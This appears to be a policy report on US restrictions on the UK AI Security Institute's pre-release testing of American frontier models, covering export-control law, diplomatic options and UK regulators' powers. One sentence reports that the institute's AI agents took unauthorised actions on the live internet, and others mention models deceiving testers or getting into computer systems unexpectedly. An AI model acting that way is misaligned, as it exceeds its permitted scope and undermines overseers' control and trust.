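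An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the restriction a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. A ruling would show how much of AISI's testing the US government can lawfully forbid.

### How showing something to a foreigner becomes an export

Most exports involve sending something abroad, but US law also recognises "deemed exports". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines these as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person here is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

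If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a British AISI tester sitting next to her, US law treats this as an export to Britain. The engineer's company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same code to London.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations call this sharing a "release". A release can happen through a spoken or written exchange, or when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code. The regulations also restrict handing over passwords or keys when the company knows they will expose controlled technology. These definitions fit some parts of model access much better than others.

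| Part of model access | Could export controls cover it? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights sent to Britain | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item |
| Weights or source code examined at the developer's US office | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Meetings with engineers and internal documents | Yes, where they reveal controlled technology, such as how to build the model |
| Remote use, with testers sending questions and reading answers | Disputed |
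| A particular answer from the model | Possibly, if it contains information needed to make or use another controlled item |

A secure enclave in Britain might not avoid the problem. The regulations exempt unclassified technology that a company sends or stores with end-to-end encryption, but an enclave has to decrypt the weights to run the model. It is unclear whether the exemption would still apply then.

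Most of AISI's work depends on remote use, where the US government's case for applying export controls is weakest. Mayer Brown points to opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

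The government would probably answer that heavy use of a model can reveal its abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this. It compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as a deemed export.

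Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might count as technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This would be a problem for AISI, whose tests of models without safeguards are designed to draw out such answers. However, Lutnick does not seem to have relied on this theory. His letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

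Model weights are the clearest target for export controls, but the rules on them are also unsettled. The Biden administration added a control specifically on weights in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May that it was rescinding the rule, but BIS's published regulations still contained part of it in 2026. A developer asked to send its weights to a British government facility would therefore want legal advice, and probably written approval from BIS, before agreeing.

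### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This suggests that US officials had some influence over who got the model, but Anthropic did not say that they had told it to exclude AISI.

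That month, Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee, about the decision. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so AISI had not lost early access to every American model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply. Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear from these accounts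 whether AISI had tested those models before their launch.

It is also unclear when the request began. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request caused the loss of access to Mythos 5.1, but Politico did not report the request until three weeks after that model's release. A senior US official told Politico that the US already had a policy of reviewing every new frontier model first. If so, officials may have raised it with Anthropic before September. Another possible explanation for the loss of access is a commitment Anthropic made in June, while trying to get its models back. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The terms are not public and may not cover later models.

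### Was the request legally binding?

The September request probably had no legal force, but the public evidence does not settle the matter.

| | June order | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The Commerce Secretary | The Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico |
| What it covered | Access by all foreigners to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AISI's access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models |
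| Legal basis | Export control law | None made public |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil penalties | None known |
| Public evidence | The letter itself | Unnamed US sources and a British official |
| How it ended | A letter of 30 June | A reported reversal on 11 October |

The power to require an export licence belongs to the Commerce Department, and none of the reports mentions a licence or a second letter from Lutnick. The officials who described the policy also called it a request. But "is informed" letters are normally confidential, so a letter that affected only AISI could have stayed secret. The June letter became public because its effects were impossible to hide and someone gave Bloomberg a copy.

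A request may have been enough anyway. In July Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they did not follow the voluntary review process. One letter had already cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models. Few companies in Anthropic's position would go ahead with a scheduled British test if doing so risked a similar order.

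### How Britain regained access

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access (Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit.

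The word "retain" is generous, because de Zoete had acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, though ministers had never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the gap between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption may have been longer if officials made the request before Politico learned of it.

Narayan's evidence was also weaker than it seemed. According to The Indian Express, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had reported that the request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model did not show that either company had resumed cooperation.

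Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). The access was useful as well as early, because AISI received this version without the usual safeguards (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed publicly that AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1. There was no sign of a new American restriction on AISI by early December.

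The White House has not published any terms for the restored access. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Without a published agreement, it is hard to know what would happen if the next model were more dangerous or the two governments fell out over something else.

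### How the US government gets its own access

The US government's own tester, CAISI, also began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. At the time, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback.

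CAISI now has an advantage over AISI because it belongs to the same department as BIS. Kessler told Congress that CAISI assesses frontier models for the department. If CAISI finds a serious danger, BIS can restrict foreign access to the model. AISI can report the same danger to British ministers, but they have no equivalent power over an American developer.

President Trump added a second channel on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. The government develops classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before anyone else gets it. After that, "trusted partners"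 receive early access.

The order is voluntary, but Kessler's warning about BIS's powers gives developers a strong reason to comply. OpenAI let the government review a new model in June but said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It wants federally funded research centres to check the agency's work, and it wants the criteria for choosing trusted partners to be published.

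Without such criteria, AISI cannot tell whether a foreign government body could qualify. Even if AISI qualified, it would have to wait for the US government to finish testing. If the US government took its full 30 days and AISI then took 20 working days, the developer would have to hold back a finished model for almost two months. The two governments could save a month by testing at the same time, but the September request ruled that out.

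The third channel is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It relies on the companies' own controls and on auditors they hire. CNA (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for the first steps.

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
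- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

None of these steps gives AISI a model to test or a right to see an auditor's findings. They could still help indirectly, because a company with better records and controls would have more to show a British tester if the US government allowed it.

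The administration has also begun to use firmer language. Its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

### America first, or both at once?

The White House says it wants to secure American systems before the developers share new models with other countries. This is a serious reason, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and every additional tester adds to the risk of a leak. AISI's agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in July, two months before the request. Britain wants the same head start. In October Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that he wanted to find weaknesses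 in government systems before attackers did.

The official who spoke to Politico also gave a cruder reason: "because they're American companies". That reason would justify keeping harmless models from AISI as well as dangerous ones, however good AISI's security was.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. Britain and the United States use much of the same software, so a flaw that threatens an American hospital may also threaten a British one. If only the Americans know about the flaw, British defenders lose time. A second team of testers may also find problems that the first missed.

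This is a good argument for sharing models and findings, but it does not show that AISI needs to get every model on the same day as CAISI. A US review of a week or two would probably do Britain little harm if AISI still had enough time to test the model before launch. The September request was a problem because, as far as anyone outside the two governments knows, it had no time limit, so a developer could have launched a model before AISI could test it.

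### Why a British duty to disclose would not lift a US ban

Suppose Parliament requires developers to give AISI access to any frontier model 20 working days before selling it in Britain. An American company is preparing to comply when it receives a letter like Lutnick's, which requires a licence before any foreigner can use the model.

Under section 734.12 of the export regulations, complying with the British law does not relieve the company of its duty to comply with American law. The company can apply for a licence, but if BIS has used section 744.22, its officials start from a presumption of refusal. The company risks American penalties if it gives AISI access without a licence, but it breaks British law if it sells the model in Britain without giving AISI access.

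A developer can obey both governments by keeping the model off the British market until it gets a licence. The British law would then protect British customers from an untested product, but AISI still would not have the model, and ministers would learn nothing about what an attacker elsewhere could do with it. Parliament could write an exception for companies that a foreign government has forbidden to cooperate. This would be fairer to the developer but still would not give AISI the model. In either case, only the US government could lift its ban.

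A British duty would be more useful against a request like the one in September. A developer under no legal obligation to AISI has little reason to refuse the White House. If British law required the test, the company could tell US officials that complying with their request would mean breaking that law or giving up British sales. The officials might then back down or turn the request into an order. They would at least have to find a legal basis for an order, and the company or its customers could challenge it in court.

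## What could diplomacy guarantee?

Diplomacy could get Britain a promise that the US government will not block AISI's tests, but it could not make a developer hand over a model. An agreement between two governments does not bind a private company unless one of them also has a law to enforce it. Britain does not yet have a binding promise, because neither of its two written understandings with the United States on AI testing creates a legal duty. The US government suspended one of them in December 2025 over a trade dispute.

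### How firmly each instrument binds

The two governments could record a promise about access in at least five ways.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial understanding | Nobody in law | Either side changes its mind |
| Memorandum between the two institutes | Nobody in law, though staff may plan their work around it | Either side gives notice or stops cooperating |
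| Executive agreement | Both governments, if they draft it as binding | Either government withdraws after the agreed notice |
| Treaty approved by the US Senate | Both governments | Usually the same, but withdrawal attracts more attention |
| Standing exemption in US export rules | US officials, while the rule lasts | The Commerce Department amends the rule, or Congress does if it wrote the exemption into an Act |

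The White House has published no terms for AISI's restored access, so Britain has relied since October on a ministerial understanding, the weakest of the five.

A President can make an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Britain treats both as treaties if they are binding, and ministers normally lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. A Senate vote does not guarantee that the US will stay in a treaty, since Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Getting Senate approval also takes time. Tony Blair and George W. Bush signed a treaty on defence trade in 2007, but it did not come into force until 2012, and companies then made little use of it because of its conditions. If a treaty on model access also took five years, companies would release several generations of models before it came into force.

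An export exemption has a practical advantage over the other four, because a developer's lawyers can read it and advise that a test is legal. US rules already include such an exemption for some exports to the agencies of cooperating governments, including Britain's. But a special order like the one in June might override an ordinary exemption, so an exemption for AISI would need an express term to prevent this.

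### The 2024 memorandum between the institutes

Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They also intended to share information, subject to national laws and contracts.

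The exception for contracts matters because each institute gets its models from developers. If OpenAI's agreement with the American institute forbids the institute to pass on what it learns, the memorandum does not override that. The summary also contains no promise to share access to models, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the memorandum on its website as an agreement to "share model access". Either the full text goes further than the summary, or AISI's description overstates what was agreed.

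In practice the institutes went further, and in 2024 they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Both governments wanted the partnership to work, and the companies agreed to the tests. But the memorandum contained no provision that Britain could invoke in September 2026, when the White House no longer wanted AISI to test new models alongside its American counterpart. Neither government appears to have formally ended the memorandum.

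### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between AISI and CAISI.

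The passage on testing is one item in a long list. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the institutes are to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchange staff. The two governments did not promise to test models together or to let each other's institute see a model before release, and they stated that the deal creates no legally binding obligations. *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the deal does not commit either government to specific changes in law or policy.

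Either side can end the deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. This notice period did not protect Britain when the US government paused the deal, because another clause makes the deal operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, announced on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. US officials were reportedly frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, which are unrelated to AI safety.

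Work on the US-UK tech deal tentatively restarted in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy, according to Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. *СМИ* (2026), an account of the same Financial Times story by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, adds that the AI and quantum parts were not moving. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the revival was still only partial by late October. The governments had not settled their disputes over online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% charge on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces.

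The dispute over Britain's digital services tax shows how easily other quarrels could affect testing. In August the Trump administration threatened Britain with a 100% tariff and insisted that this was "not a bluff", according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Britain said it was willing to discuss the tax. The US government wants several things from Britain on trade, so ministers might include model access in a wider bargain. A later row about beef or social media could then interrupt tests of models for biological-weapons risks. A separate security agreement would be safer, though it might be harder to get.

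### What the Data Access Agreement did

The UK-US Data Access Agreement is the closest precedent for removing an American legal obstacle. US law used to bar American technology companies from giving the contents of emails and messages directly to foreign police, so a company that obeyed a British warrant risked breaking American law. British investigators had to ask the US Justice Department for help, and an American court then had to approve the search. This process could take many months.

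In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which allowed the US government to lift this bar by executive agreement for countries whose laws adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Britain and the United States signed their agreement in October 2019, and it came into force three years later.

1. A British authority obtains an order under British law in a case of serious crime. It may not target Americans or people in the United States.
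2. A British government unit checks that the order complies with the agreement and sends it to the company.
3. The company answers directly, without an American court having to approve the order.
4. If the company objects and the British side cannot satisfy it, it can take the objection to the US government, which can decide that the agreement does not cover that order.

A model access agreement could assure companies in advance that cooperating with Britain would not break American law. The US government would probably want to keep a veto over individual cases. This would be tolerable if officials had to issue any veto in writing, give a reason and meet a deadline.

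The agreement also limits how each government can use the data. American prosecutors need British permission to use it in certain death penalty cases, and British prosecutors need American permission in cases that raise free speech concerns. Similar limits could apply to the use of AISI's findings.

But companies' duty to answer requests under the Data Access Agreement comes from British laws on surveillance and criminal evidence, not from the agreement itself. Parliament had already written those laws to cover companies abroad. Britain has no equivalent law for AI models. If ministers copied the agreement without one, OpenAI could let AISI test a model but would not have to.

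The obstacles also differ. Congress had banned the sharing of messages by statute, so everyone knew what an agreement had to lift. AISI's difficulty comes mostly from officials' discretion, and nobody can list in advance every reason the White House might have for objecting to a future model. An access agreement would be easier to start because the administration could probably relax its own policy without Congress, but the next administration could also undo it more easily.

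Even the Data Access Agreement is less secure than its statutory basis suggests. Its initial term was five years, to October 2027, and either government can leave with a month's notice. After reports in 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, some members of Congress wanted to use the agreement as leverage.

The US government accepted this lopsided arrangement, which is encouraging for Britain. In late 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests under it, while American authorities had made 63. The United States still benefited, because the agreement spared its companies a conflict of laws and its officials a lot of work.

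### What the AUKUS exemptions did

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Its best-known project is a new class of nuclear-powered submarine, but the three countries also planned to share other advanced technology, including AI. American arms export rules hindered this sharing because companies needed a licence even to discuss some designs with a British partner.

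In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Britain and Australia from many of these licences if their export controls were comparable to American ones and they offered a similar exemption in return. The State Department was not satisfied at its first review, but gave its approval in August 2024. The exemption began on 1 September, almost three years after the partnership was announced.

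The exemption has three main conditions. The goods or information must stay within the three countries, both sender and recipient must be approved organisations, and the item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.

A system of approved organisations would suit model access well. The US government could vet AISI once and then let any developer work with it, instead of making a separate decision about every model. Officials would presumably examine its computer security first, and AISI would have to show what it has changed since the July incident.

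The list of excluded technologies is more worrying for Britain. The United States kept some of its most sensitive technology out of the exemption, including many missile items. If it did the same with AI, AISI could test ordinary models freely but would still need permission to test the models it most needs to examine, those with the most dangerous abilities.

Like the Data Access Agreement, the exemption allows a company to cooperate but doesn't require it to. An arms manufacturer that wants to sell to Britain already has reason enough to cooperate, but an AI developer earns nothing from a government test.

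The Commerce Department, which controls exports of AI models, has also made an AUKUS concession to Britain. In April 2024 it removed many licence requirements for Britain and Australia, treating them almost as favourably as Canada. This did not help in June 2026, because the order to Anthropic made no exception for allies. Being a trusted ally will not protect AISI unless that protection is written into the rules.

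### Terms for a UK-US access agreement

A useful agreement would have to cover informal requests like the one that interrupted access in September, as well as formal orders. Its terms might look like this.

| Term | A workable version |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model that a US agency tests before release, and any other that AISI and CAISI agree to add |
| Order of testing | AISI and US agencies test at the same time, except that US agencies may start up to 10 days earlier if a model has dangerous hacking abilities |
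| Deadline | If an American review delays AISI, the US government asks the developer to leave AISI 20 working days before launch |
| Staff | The United States accepts British security clearance for named AISI staff |
| Onward sharing | AISI may warn British ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre immediately, but needs US consent to pass findings to other countries |
| Suspension | The US government gives 30 days' written notice with reasons, or 72 hours' in an emergency, and tests already under way continue |
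| Requests to developers | No US agency orders or asks a developer to withhold a covered model from AISI, except by the suspension procedure |

Tying the list of models to American tests would avoid a long argument about definitions and ensure that AISI knew at least as much as CAISI about which models deserved attention. But the US government could shorten the list by testing less, so AISI would need a way to propose additions. The list should also include models that developers use only internally, if a US agency tests them.

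The order of testing would probably be the hardest term to agree. Trump's executive order asks developers to give US agencies up to 30 days first, so simultaneous testing would require an exception for AISI. A 10-day head start for the US is a compromise that would still give it time to warn its own hospitals and banks first. If the American review took the full 30 days and AISI joined on day 10, AISI would finish its 20 working days on about day 38, delaying the developer by about eight days beyond the US review. If AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish, it would finish on about day 58, a delay of about 28 days.

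Security clearance is a familiar problem for the two governments, which have had a general agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 1961. But AISI recruits internationally, and US export rules can treat sharing technology with a French employee in London as an export to France. The agreement should therefore cover all cleared staff, whatever their nationality. The US government might refuse to cover some nationalities, and AISI would then have to keep those staff off certain tests.

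The rule on sharing findings could clash with British foreign policy. 10 Downing Street said in the release about Burnham's evidence to MPs that he was opening up AISI's expertise to other countries. American officials will want to be sure that this does not include what AISI learns from unreleased American models. AISI can teach Canadian or Japanese testers its methods without revealing particular results, but it would need to keep methods and results clearly separate.

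The suspension clause is there because the Technology Prosperity Deal required notice to end the deal but not to pause it. Thirty days would give AISI time to finish most tests and ministers time to object. An American President could still ignore the clause, and no court could realistically stop him, but he would be breaking a written promise to an ally rather than changing an unpublished policy.

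The best realistic combination would be a binding executive agreement to deal with requests, backed by an export exemption for AISI to deal with licences. Even with both, AISI would depend on developers' consent until Parliament passed a law.

### What Britain can offer in return

The United States needs AISI less than Britain needs American models, but Britain does have something to trade. AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI, so if the two institutes divided the work on a new model, CAISI would get results it could not afford to produce alone. In April AISI checked Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find new security flaws. As Technology Secretary, Kendall (2026) pointed out in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that the findings were widely reported around the world. Independent checks like this also help the US government decide whether to believe American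 companies' claims.

Britain could lend staff as well. Both existing memoranda mention exchanges, and AISI has had an office in San Francisco, near the main developers, since 2024. A British specialist working inside CAISI would help it directly and give AISI early warning of American concerns.

The most valuable thing Britain can offer may be its classified knowledge. It has its own signals intelligence agency, nuclear weapons scientists and a government laboratory for chemical and biological defence at Porton Down. They can help write tests that a private evaluator could not, and can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is actually dangerous or only sounds dangerous. A similar exchange began in 1958, when the US Congress loosened the law on nuclear secrets after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb, and the two countries began to share weapons designs. Britain got access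 partly because it already knew enough to be a useful partner.

American officials could reply that the National Security Agency, which judges the hacking ability of new models, is far larger than AISI and does not need its help. They would probably be right about cyber tests, but less clearly so about biology or research on whether models deceive their testers, where AISI's specialists would be hard to replace. Kendall argued that a country gets leverage by being an "indispensable partner". AISI is not indispensable to the US government, but it may be useful enough that the US would lose more than it gained by excluding it.

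Threatening to withhold AISI's results would be a poor tactic, because British users would probably be exposed to the same flaws.

### Sharing results instead of models

The US government could test a model itself and send Britain the results. This would avoid most of the security objections, since no British tester would need to use the model. It would also be quick, and developers would have to support only one team.

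Britain's medicines regulator already does something similar. Since 2024 it has been able to rely on assessments by several foreign counterparts, including the American one, when it decides whether to approve a drug. However, drug companies must by law submit extensive evidence to those regulators, and the methods for judging it are well established. AI testing has neither advantage. If CAISI reported that a model gave no serious help with a biological weapon, AISI could not judge that finding without the full test report.

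A better version would let AISI supply some of the questions. CAISI would run them on the model and return the full answers, so Britain could investigate its own concerns without an account on the developer's system. Like a secure enclave, this would suit fixed lists of questions better than tests of agents, which testers often need to change as they go. AISI would also have to show its questions to the Americans, but that is a smaller sacrifice than showing them to a company, because the two countries already share intelligence.

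Shared results would be a reasonable fallback during a short American review but a poor permanent substitute for access, because Britain would learn only what the US government had looked for and was willing to pass on.

### The international network of institutes

Britain chairs NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, which began in 2024. Its members run joint exercises to compare and improve their methods. One exercise, which AISI published in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaking sensitive information.

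Joint tests help members find out whether a result depends on the model or on how someone ran the test. Testers in different countries can also try the same task in several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But the network owns no models and has no power to demand them, so each member depends on what developers or its own government will give it.

The network could become more useful if its members asked for access together. A developer might refuse Kenya or even Britain, but it would find it harder to refuse Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Union at once, because they are a much larger market. Members could also agree to accept one institute's tests, which would save developers from repeating the same work ten times. AISI would be a natural choice to run them. However, sharing the results would need the consent of the United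 States, which is also a member.

Kendall said in April that Britain should work more closely with "middle powers" on AI, though she insisted this would not weaken its relationship with the United States. At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Such a coalition might give AISI more reliable access than a group without the United States, but the US government would set the terms.

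### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's most ambitious plan is an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Under its four guardrails, humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits.

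The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to providing model access, but Burnham has not said who would choose the experts, what they could see or whether they would test models before release. An auditor hired by the developer might satisfy it. For AISI's purposes, the compact would need to let governments test dangerous models before release, with safeguards off and enough time.

Even then, the G20 would be an awkward place to arrange access. Its members include China and Russia, and no American administration is likely to promise them access to unreleased American models. The compact could more plausibly establish that each government should have models independently tested, and leave allies to arrange access among themselves.

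The timetable is slow as well. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, says the Miami summit in December 2026 was not expected to have a separate session on AI, and detailed talks would follow in 2027. Officials were considering starting with technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. An unnamed Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

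The compact does have some industry support. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended King Charles's launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. However, the backers did not design the principles to shape regulation, and the King cannot negotiate the terms on which companies open their models.

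### Trump's objection and Bailey's alternative

Trump has rejected any form of global oversight of the big American AI companies, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*. His administration argues that countries should pursue growth and innovation, and that heavy regulation would hold the technology back. Another reasonable objection to global oversight is democratic, because Americans could not vote out an international body that blocked an American product.

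The US government has already put much of this position to the G20. In September, G20 ministers agreed the Carolina Principles, which call on members to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). Trump wanted leaders to adopt them in Miami. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its language when they act at home. If leaders adopted the principles, opponents of a new British AI regulator could quote them against it.

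Under the same principles, governments and companies should work together more closely to vet new technologies. AISI, which is not a regulator, already does this. Britain could therefore argue that giving AISI access is consistent with what the Americans proposed.

Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, has made a narrower case than Burnham's that may have a better chance in Washington. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in the major economies. At the end of August he told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A month later he argued that governments should understand and control powerful systems before they turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*).

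On 26 November Bailey called for international action to improve model testing before and after deployment, according to Reuters' *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale*. He said other countries needed to join in, whatever they thought of multilateralism. In an interview with Politico he also asked for access to the American companies' latest models.

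Because Bailey puts testing first, the US government could accept much of his proposal without accepting a global regulator. American banks have as much interest as British ones in finding a model's hacking abilities early. The Financial Stability Board could encourage its members to cooperate on such tests, but it cannot order a developer to take part, and its remit would not cover biological weapons. Its members would also need somebody to run the tests, and most central banks have no equivalent of AISI.

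Burnham's campaign for global rules could make it harder for Britain to get the bilateral agreement it needs more urgently. If American officials saw AISI as the testing arm of an international regulator, they would have a new reason to withhold models from it. British negotiators would do better to present AISI's access as security cooperation between allies and pursue it separately, without waiting for Manchester.

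## What can UK regulators already compel?

Several British regulators can force a company to hand over information about an AI model, and Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also make the company run a test. But each regulator may use its powers only for the job Parliament gave it, such as protecting children online or keeping banks stable. None of those jobs includes finding out whether a new general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon. The regulators have considerable power over a model only once it forms part of a regulated British service.

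### Ofcom can order a test and watch it

Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can require a company to "obtain or generate information", so the company may have to run a new test and report the results. If Ofcom gives at least seven days' notice, it can also have someone watch the test remotely in real time.

Ofcom can send these notices to search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content with one another. It can also send them to anyone else who appears to have information it needs, or to be able to generate it. If a social network builds its chatbot on an OpenAI model, Ofcom could demand test results from both the network and OpenAI. It is less clear whether Ofcom could make OpenAI let it watch. The duty to let Ofcom watch extends to some businesses that help a regulated service to operate, and a court might have to decide whether supplying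 the model counts as such help.

If Ofcom suspected that an AI search tool gives children instructions for self-harm, it could write 500 questions, require the company to put them to the tool, and watch the answers appear. It might also ask for a second round with a filter switched off, to see how much protection the filter provides. The test would have to be proportionate to Ofcom's purpose, and the company would see all the questions.

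The Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom has said these include chatbots that search several websites or let users share content with each other. In early 2026, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, Ofcom investigated X, the social network where the images spread. It said the Act did not let it investigate the creation of the images in the separate Grok app. In February, ministers promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. That would cover more products, but not a model with no users outside the company that built it.

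Ofcom has three other ways to investigate a provider. It can carry out an audit, which may include entering the premises and examining documents and equipment. During an investigation, it can interview current and former employees. It can also require, at the provider's expense, a skilled person's report, in which an outside expert investigates questions set by Ofcom. The provider's suppliers must give the expert reasonable help, so a developer could have to explain a model it had sold to a social network.

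Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is more. A provider that ignores an information notice commits an offence, as does one that lies, destroys evidence or encrypts files to stop Ofcom from reading them. These offences apply only to providers of regulated services, so a developer that merely supplied the model would probably face civil penalties instead. Ofcom's non-binding *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* explains when and how it might use each power.

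### The CMA can order a test for a different purpose

Since January 2025, section 69, in the *Digital Markets* part of the 2024 Act, has allowed the CMA to make a company "perform a specified demonstration or test" or temporarily change how it treats some or all of its users. A developer cannot refuse to provide information merely because it is stored abroad.

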